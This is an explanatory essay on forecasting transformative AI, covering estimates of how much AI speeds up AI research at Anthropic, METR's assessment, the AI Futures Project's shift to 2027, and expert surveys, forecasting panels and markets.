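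An r estimated this way may also be too high for a company with a fixed number of chips. In the past, companies ran more experiments as they hired more staff, but in an explosion driven by software alone, AI labour grows while computing power for experiments stays the same. The outcome then depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of a standard economic model and got conflicting results.

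The AI Futures Project doubts that past efficiency trends are the best guide, and focuses on research taste. It asks whether better taste alone, without more chips or better coding, could lead to a "taste-only singularity", in which each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes less time than the last. The answer depends on how much more the best researchers get from an experiment than the median researcher, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas become harder to find.

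In the median case of the December 2025 model, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. If the first took six months, five doublings would take nearly four years. Doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. In 17%, each took at most about 70% as long as the last, which was the rate in the *AI 2027* model. At that rate, the same five doublings would take less than a year and a half. The two cases differ much more in what happens after AI takes over research than in when it takes over.

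Progress could also start to accelerate before AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to the ECI. If r is 1, progress sustains itself only if those seven points also triple research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

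To estimate the actual figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. There was no clear evidence of any gain when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a tenfold gain.

The average gain of 9% per point is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, and speeding up engineers raises total research output by less than it raises their own, because research also needs chips. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last ten points, it would have been about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing, so the average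 is weak evidence about the next model.

An acceleration in AI progress could stop after it has started. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced that process's computation to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. This burst of progress would look like the start of an intelligence explosion until the other process took up nearly all the computation. Some algorithms also work well only in very large training runs, so a company that discovered one might still have to wait for enough chips to use it.

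In a July 2026 note for METR about the paper, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham describe its calibration as very loose and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They think the most uncertain number is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. AI companies could help measure it by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

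## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Published estimates of how much AI speeds up technical work range from a slowdown to a twelvefold speedup, partly because researchers have measured different things. AI could make someone five times as fast at writing code, but coding is only part of research, and research is only part of the reason new models improve, because computing power grows too. Forecasters can start from the coding speedup and estimate its effect on the pace of progress, or they can measure the pace of progress and infer how much AI contributed.

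### Trials with developers

In an early 2025 trial with 16 open-source developers, METR randomly assigned which of their tasks they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about 20%, according to Kwa's (2026) note on uplift at Anthropic. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date and the developers had little practice with them, so the slowdown is no guide to 2026. The 40-point gap between the developers' estimate and the measured effect still matters, because most of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

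METR ran another trial in late 2025, and in February 2026 it reported speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR thought these figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to join a trial where they might have to do some of their work without it. This problem gets worse as AI improves, and Kwa writes that developers now want to use AI so much that METR can't run such a trial. The 2026 figures are therefore closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

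### Surveys of staff

Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's judgement. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders how much AI had changed the speed of their work and, separately, its value. A researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but if the dashboard is worth only an hour of ordinary work, the researcher has produced no more value in that hour than they would have without AI.

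The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people gave at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also be unrepresentative.

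Anthropic's surveys of its staff give higher numbers but use weaker methods. Fewer than 20 people answered the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February risk report and criticised its size, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

In the spring, after Claude Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic, employees reported an average fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question the employees had been given and how long they had spent answering it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October the average had reached about twelvefold for the best internal model. Those answers came from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated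 them as very loose evidence.

### From lines of code to research

Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Kwa tried to work out what this means for research. In the simplest version, a researcher's uplift is

U = M^β,

where M is the increase in code output and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If β is a half and AI helps with nothing except code, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.8.

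The result barely depends on whether code can replace other kinds of research work. If it mostly can't, researchers shift their time away from coding, so producing eight times as much code requires AI to make coding about 23 times as fast. The time this frees for other work raises their total output 2.75-fold. If code can replace much of the other work, researchers spend most of their time coding, so the same increase in code requires AI to make coding only about five times as fast, and their total output rises 2.9-fold.

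The quality of the code matters more. AI probably speeds up work on low-stakes code more than work on critical code, which lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer programs than needed for the same task. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though this figure is very uncertain. If AI lengthens Anthropic's code by the same factor, the uplift is only about 2. Researchers may also be writing code they don't need because AI makes it easy and fun. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for coding agents alone, and thinks help with other tasks could raise the total.

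A researcher uplift of 2.5 makes research less than 2.5 times as fast, because experiments also need compute. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes an uplift of 3.5.

### A date from three numbers

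Kokotajlo's simple forecast of an Automated Coder in May 2028 assumes that coding uplift is 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that the threshold for an Automated Coder is an uplift of 20.

The starting value of 2 is a compromise between METR's trial, Anthropic's fourfold survey result and a private estimate by Greenblatt of 1.7 for all AI research labour. The doubling time also draws on Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, so it doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo went to five months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. METR's survey respondents also reported slower growth, from an uplift of 1.3 in March 2025 to 2 a year later, which means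 uplift minus 1 doubled about every seven months.

The forecasters say that employees can exaggerate without distorting the doubling time, as long as the exaggeration doesn't grow. This is true if everyone inflates uplift minus 1 by the same factor, but not if everyone adds a fixed amount. Correcting for an error of 40 percentage points, as in METR's 2025 trial, would turn the reported uplift of 1.25 into a slowdown, leaving no growth rate to calculate.

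The table shows how the date changes with the starting uplift and the doubling time, with the threshold kept at 20.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 | June 2030 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |

The October polls allow an early test. If a twelvefold gain is real and applies to coding, uplift is less than one doubling short of the threshold of 20, and the Automated Coder should arrive by about February 2027 even if uplift takes five months to double. If Anthropic still needs its programmers in the summer of 2027, either the polls were far too high or the threshold is too low.

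### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR measured how fast Anthropic's models are improving and asked how much of the change AI caused. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included scores for unreleased models. METR dated these models from the day most employees could use them, and didn't ask to test them itself.

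Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, its estimates of this ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these sets of assumptions fit the data about equally well.

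METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. The 1.9 figure would be too high if Anthropic's earlier figures understated its progress, which they may have. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make 1.4 a poor guide to Anthropic.

Most of the METR team concluded from the scores and from confidential evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. They were confident that training compute had not grown fast enough to explain the change. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff did not agree on AI's share. AI by itself could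 not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but researchers told METR of "signs of life".

Outsiders can do little to check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy on scaling, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

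Anthropic had reasons to want both a high number and a low one. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome fast progress. But its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its Risk Report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2x and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

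METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but it uses their models for free and acknowledges that it could lose access if it criticises redactions. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict of interest checked the member's work.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

A doubled pace of progress implies that AI is speeding up researchers much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers are sped up about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

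Suppose software and computation each normally provide half of the growth in effective compute. If total growth doubles while computation's contribution stays the same, software's contribution has to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5. If software normally provides two thirds of the growth, its contribution has to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra gives the same range, 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because both the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

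Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally in software research, so the speed of research rises with the square root of labour. Under that assumption, software progress that is 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. At the old pace, hiring and new chips made up for this. Faster progress makes ideas harder to find more quickly, but the human workforce doesn't grow any faster, so AI's uplift has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the required uplift would be roughly 10, but stresses that it could be much higher or lower. A tenfold uplift means each researcher does ten days of work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers who must coordinate with each other.

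Cotra is surprised by how closely this matches the twelvefold gain in the staff polls. The match is less impressive because the calculation is flexible. The table repeats the calculation for the range of accelerations that would not have surprised METR. It attributes 80% of each acceleration to AI and omits the final step, which accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

| Pace of progress, relative to before | AI's part alone | Software progress needed | Labour uplift needed |
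|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 1.4–1.5 times | 1.8–2.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 2.2–2.6 times | 4.8–6.8 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 3.4–4.2 times | 12–18 times |

The low end of the range requires an uplift for researchers of only about 2, which is close to what ordinary technical workers report and below Kwa's estimate for Anthropic's coding agents. Much of the public evidence is therefore compatible with a modest acceleration. For the central estimate to be right, either uplift must have grown quickly between the second quarter, which Kwa's estimate covers, and October, or AI must have been helping a great deal with work other than code.

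The square root matters even more. In Kwa's February model, labour has an exponent of about 0.21 with middle values, well below Cotra's 0.5, so doubling software progress would take 27 times as much labour. Someone who thinks computing power limits research that severely should doubt that AI labour caused most of the acceleration. The conclusion would also be weaker if Anthropic's workforce has been growing faster than it used to, because human researchers would then have supplied some of the extra labour that Cotra credits to AI.

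### The AI Futures Project's move to 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts sharply earlier. They estimated from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three. His median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was then the end of 2028. All the forecasters now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

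They used six main methods, three of which leave out any further acceleration from AI.

| Method | Forecast for a SAR | Further acceleration from AI included |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on the treatment of uncertain inputs | No |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | No |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 | No |
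| Extend the rise in uplift gained from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | December 2027 if the staff reports are accurate, July 2027 if all the speed-up came in the past year | Partly, through the rising gain per point |
| Davidson's toy model of self-improving software | Sometime in 2027 | Yes |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 | Yes |

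The forecasters got the February date by running their existing model many times and discarding the simulations that didn't match METR's estimate. In a typical remaining simulation, AI's research taste equalled a median researcher's in September 2026, which helps to explain why the SAR comes so soon. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the SAR came later than February. The straight-line forecast for research taste is more persuasive because it gives 2027 without relying on such unusual simulations.

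The August model gave this result less than a 4% chance, so either the model or the measurement could be wrong. To move from 4% to even odds that the speed-up is real, a forecaster needs evidence that is 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. The published index alone, with its range of 1.1 to 2.9, is much too weak for that. METR's confidential evidence might be strong enough, but readers have to trust METR about it.

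Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters should not have been so surprised, because the AI companies had been saying for months that their research was speeding up. Six weeks before METR's assessment, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If 4% was too low to begin with, METR's evidence doesn't have to be as strong to be convincing. But those earlier warnings also came from the companies, so they add less independent support than the same number of outside warnings would.

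### Ways the inference could fail

Anthropic's models could be improving faster on benchmarks than at research. The index covers tasks with clear answers, which AI companies can also use for training. If Anthropic put more effort into such tasks after October 2025, its scores would rise faster even with its models' research judgement improving at the old rate. A March 2026 summary in METR's *Notes* gives a sense of the possible gap. It reports that project maintainers would not have accepted about half of the solutions by recent AI agents that passed the tests in a popular coding benchmark. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes differences between its best models harder to measure.

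A single large improvement can also look like a faster trend. If an index normally rises 14 points a year and one exceptional model adds another 7, growth that year is 1.5 times the usual rate, but growth over two years is only 1.25 times. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone fit this explanation, with Mythos as the exception to an otherwise unchanged rate. METR found a lasting change more plausible because of the unreleased models. A slow period before October 2025 would also exaggerate the acceleration. If the cause was a one-off gain, a repeat of METR's measurement in autumn 2027 should show a pace much closer to the old one.

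Even a real acceleration caused by AI might not continue. If the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour uplift, as in Cotra's calculation, doubling it again would take another fourfold rise in uplift, from about 10 to 40, even before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. More chips would help, and Kwa estimates that tripling computing power every year raises research input about 1.6-fold annually. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

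Nearly all of the new evidence also comes from one company. The index, the staff polls and the figures on automated tasks are Anthropic's, so the methods that use them could share the same errors. A forecast of the first SAR requires only one company to get there, so slower progress elsewhere would not by itself refute it. But the forecast does require Anthropic to be improving faster than the field used to, not just catching up with its rivals. The best public check on that is the 1.4-fold figure for all developers, which supports a smaller change than the one the 2027 forecasts rely on.

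## Surveys of researchers, forecasting panels and markets

The 2027 forecasts come from a few people who rely heavily on evidence from one company. AI researchers as a group and the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have given much later dates. But neither group had to explain how it reached its dates, and rewording a question has shifted the researchers' answers more than any year of AI progress has.

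### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published in one of six leading conferences and journals. That was about 20,000 people, of whom 2,778 (about 15%) took part. According to the *FAQ* on its methods, AI Impacts tried to get a typical sample by paying respondents and by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", so that the survey wouldn't mainly attract people who worry about AI.

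A low response rate skews a survey's results if the people who don't respond hold different views from those who do. AI Impacts found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and Grace and colleagues report that this group expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than everyone else. Full participation would therefore have made the forecast slightly earlier.

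It is harder to know how much thought went into the answers. The survey takes about 15 minutes, and only about 10% of respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts recommends treating the dates as rough estimates. It argues that they are still worth collecting because policymakers have to act on some guess about the future, and many informed guesses are often better than a single unstated one.

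Some of the detailed answers suggest that few respondents had worked out which jobs AI would learn first. When Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, respondents most often chose one in computing or mathematics, ahead of science, medicine and management. Three years later, Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's merged code. The answer may be defensible, because AI that could do all of computer science could probably soon learn everything else, so that field might be among the last to be fully automated. But respondents also predicted that AI wouldn't be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper until 2042, 19 years after the survey and only five years before HLMI.

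### How the dates have moved

The surveys are better evidence of how opinion changes, because AI Impacts repeats nearly identical questions. The table shows the years by which respondents as a group gave a 50% chance of HLMI and of full automation of labour (FAOL).

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

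The HLMI date moved one year earlier between 2016 and the summer of 2022, then another 13 years earlier by the autumn of 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in the second period. Over the same two periods, the FAOL date moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, which is too erratic to reflect what researchers learned about AI.

The raw answers changed more steadily. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent to the 2016 survey gave FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 200. In 2023, the median answers to the same question were 40, 70 and 100 years.

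Forecasts for separate abilities moved much less than the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks in both 2022 and 2023, including folding laundry and finding security flaws. On average, the 2023 forecasts were only one year earlier than the 2022 ones, and for 11 of the 32 tasks they were later. HLMI depends on the hardest tasks, so its date can reasonably move further than the average. Still, the 13-year revision seems to reflect a change of mood about AI more than many revised judgements about what it can do.

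Dates from surveys before 2016 don't belong in the same table as those from AI Impacts. Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 questionnaire, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), also used the term HLMI, but for a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person. AI Impacts asks about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

### From three answers to a curve

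Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's answers, then average these distributions year by year. The group's median date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%.

A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale s. The probability that the milestone arrives around t years from now is proportional to

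t^(k − 1) × e^(−t/s).

A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can always match two of a person's answers but usually won't match the third exactly. For HLMI, the median answers were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and s = 17 comes very close, giving 5, 20 and 53 years. For FAOL, the median answers were 40, 70 and 100 years. No gamma curve passes through all three, because they are evenly spaced and a gamma curve always stretches further after the median than before it.

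Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that some of the gamma curves fitted to respondents' answers matched them very poorly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, even though it matched the respondent's other two answers. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the group's forecast hardly changed, so the odd features of the survey results come from the answers themselves.

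### Years or probabilities, tasks or occupations

AI Impacts gave a random half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the rest fixed years and asked for probabilities. A person with a settled view would answer both versions consistently, so with random assignment the two halves should have agreed.

Forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were later when respondents named probabilities than when they named years. Among those naming years, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. Among those naming probabilities, the median answer was a 30% chance within 20 years and 50% within 40. After curve fitting, the date for a 50% chance was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. The headline date of 2047 is a compromise between these two results, roughly 2040 and 2057, and Grace and colleagues don't know which version of the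 question is more accurate.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is even larger. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better than people can also do every occupation. The FAOL date should therefore be no later than the HLMI date, but in all three surveys it was more than sixty years later. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't show that any individual contradicted themselves.

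Grace and colleagues suggest several causes. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, then named an occupation likely to be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have estimated when AI would be adopted despite the instruction not to.

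The first of these explanations could account for a modest gap at most, because someone would have to expect a very long disruption to add sixty years. The others all imply that people answered whatever the wording brought to mind. So it is a mistake to quote 2047 as the view of AI researchers, as most coverage does. The organisers knew of the problem early on. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) states that its headline HLMI date is biased because it leaves out the FAOL answers.

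### Adamczewski's combined forecast

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools the answers. Adamczewski also takes the median probability for each year, while Grace and colleagues take the mean. The median gives less weight to a minority with extreme views.

| Forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
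| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The FAOL median here is 2110 instead of 2116 because Adamczewski reran the analysis.)

The combined median, 2073, is 26 years later than 2047, the date most people quote from this survey. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement, and has very low confidence that the median is a better way to pool the answers than the mean. So 2073 is no more the true opinion of AI researchers than 2047 is, and the reanalysis shows only that the same answers support either date.

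Adamczewski recommends reporting the spread of opinion instead. A quarter of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Respondents seem not to have realised how far apart they were. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

For someone forming an estimate, the most useful result in the survey is how widely opinions vary. This rules out any claim that experts agree AI will overtake people soon, or that it won't. Even in 2023, the original method gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

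### The survey of December 2024

The fourth survey went to researchers in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The respondents answered before METR introduced its time horizon metric and before most of the acceleration that the 2027 forecasts depend on, so their answers are best read as opinions from 2024.

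Respondents did not come to expect major results in mathematics any sooner. In 2023, as a group, they expected AI to be able to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a median of about 2054 from the later survey. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, the month that survey came out.

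An error of nearly thirty years on one question wouldn't show that the HLMI date is wrong by as much, because HLMI requires machines that can not only prove theorems but also wire a house. But AI researchers should have had an advantage over other people on the mathematics question, since many of them use advanced mathematics and had seen AI improve at it. If their knowledge didn't help there, it deserves less weight on a question about every kind of human work.

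### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same people for forecasts every month, so its results are recent and a change in them can't come from a change of sample. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The institute also surveys superforecasters (people with exceptional records at predicting world events) and members of the public.

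The 2050 date comes from the eighth round of questions, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that only an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50/80). This is halfway between the 50% chance by 2050 and the 75% chance by 2065, which puts the overall median at about 2057. Superforecasters also give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a conditional median of 2047. If their forecasts are spread out similarly, their overall median is in the mid-2050s.

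Surprisingly, the panellists named a later year for AGI than researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had given for HLMI. The panel's AGI doesn't have to do any physical work, and the panellists answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. Part of the explanation is that the panel's AGI must be on sale at a limited price, and that its experts had to allow for wars and pauses. The mean that Grace and colleagues used also gives more weight to the minority who expect AI very soon. The institute asked panellists to name a year, which produced earlier dates in the AI Impacts surveys, so the form of the question doesn't help explain the difference.

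The institute also describes the milestone in two different ways. Its definition sets the bar at the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote in its post describes the bar as "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Outperforming the best person in a profession is much harder than outperforming someone at the 90th percentile, so a panellist who had the footnote's version in mind should have given a later date.

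### Two answers that don't fit together

The same round asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that it would rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35% chance of an effect large enough to count as transformative AI. But the experts' median answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (80% of 25%).

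The 35% and 2057 figures could both be right if AI transforms society before it meets the panel's strict definition of AGI. Averages also run higher than medians when a few people give very high probabilities. The 35% is still the better guide to the panel's view on transformative AI, and it implies a much earlier date than 2057.

Forecasts on another question can be compared directly with a measured trend. When the round opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, a figure the institute gave panellists. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. That increase requires 2.4 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, the slow rate that METR found for the years since 2019, the horizon would reach eight hours after 17 months, in September 2027.

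A panellist who expected the horizon to reach eight hours only in 2030 had to think that the trend would slow sharply and soon. There were reasonable grounds for this, such as a shortage of chips. However, before the round closed, the longest measured horizon had already doubled to just over three hours, close to what the panel expected for the end of the year. A forecaster who uses the panel's AGI date also accepts its expectation of a slowdown, and should check whether they agree with it.

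The panel has slowly moved towards predicting larger effects from AI. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the question on these effects in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and the superforecasters' by 0.39. About three quarters stayed within a point of their first answer. By contrast, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their medians for an Automated Coder by more than a year between December 2025 and spring 2026.

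### Forecasting what the panel will think

Nobody can settle objectively whether AI has matched agriculture in importance, or whether a given system is AGI, so the institute asks its panellists to predict what the panel itself will say. This gives a vague question a definite answer, but it means the results are forecasts of the panel's opinion rather than of AI directly.

An early LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked what share of panellists would say that events had most closely matched each one. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the two can differ. A forecaster who is certain that 2030 will be a borderline case, which 23% of the panel will call rapid, would answer 23%. So would a forecaster who sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone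 will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. Only the second forecaster thinks that most of the panel might call progress rapid.

titotal and others raised this objection, and the institute corrected its report. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record the new wording: the average expert thinks that 23% of panellists "will say the state of AI most closely mirrors" the rapid scenario.

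The objection applies less strongly to the AGI question, which asks for the chance that more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. The answer is the probability of a definite event, but that event is a change in expert opinion, and the panel could recognise AGI years late or declare it early. Two people who agree about the technology can give different answers if one expects a long argument over whether some system qualifies. Such an argument is likely because the definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a panellist could withhold agreement over a single occupation that is hard to automate.

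### Metaculus and other platforms

Forecasting platforms give earlier dates than the surveys or LEAP. According to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets' central estimates in early 2026 were in the 2030s. Some of these platforms are not ordinary markets. On Metaculus, the best known for AI questions, people forecast for points and reputation, and the site combines their forecasts.

Platforms need precise rules for settling a question, and for AGI the rules can take over the forecast. Metaculus's main AGI question requires a single system that passes four tests:

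- It holds a two-hour conversation, with text, images and audio, in which judges who are trying to unmask it take it for a person.
- It assembles a complicated model car from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware.
- It scores at least 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a large set of academic exam questions.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

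The exam questions are no longer hard for the best models, so Metaculus's date depends mainly on robotics and on somebody organising the conversation test. An AI that had replaced every researcher at a leading company might still fail because it lacked good robotic hands. Conversely, a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to run a project for a month. Metaculus's milestone overlaps only loosely with the others, so averaging its date with theirs would be a mistake.

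Real-money markets have a further problem with distant dates. A contract might pay one dollar in 2040 if AGI exists by then, on a market that pays no interest on stakes. A trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere would pay at most 58 cents for it, even if certain of winning, so the price would look like a 58% chance. Someone who expects AGI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, has even less reason to tie up money in such a contract.

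Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with excellent results in public competitions, avoids the problem by publishing its members' probabilities. In January 2023 it gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. That was bold at the time, months before AI Impacts' respondents gave 2047. Samotsvety's forecast is nearly four years old, and it isn't independent of the 2027 forecasts, because Lifland has been a member of the group.

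### What interest rates imply

Few investors bet directly on AGI, but in 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that bond prices reveal whether markets expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, because a dollar will be worth less to them then, and people who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save for that time. In both cases they lend less, so borrowers have to offer higher interest. Inflation-adjusted long-term interest rates were low in 2023, so the economists concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, whether good or bad, within the next few decades.

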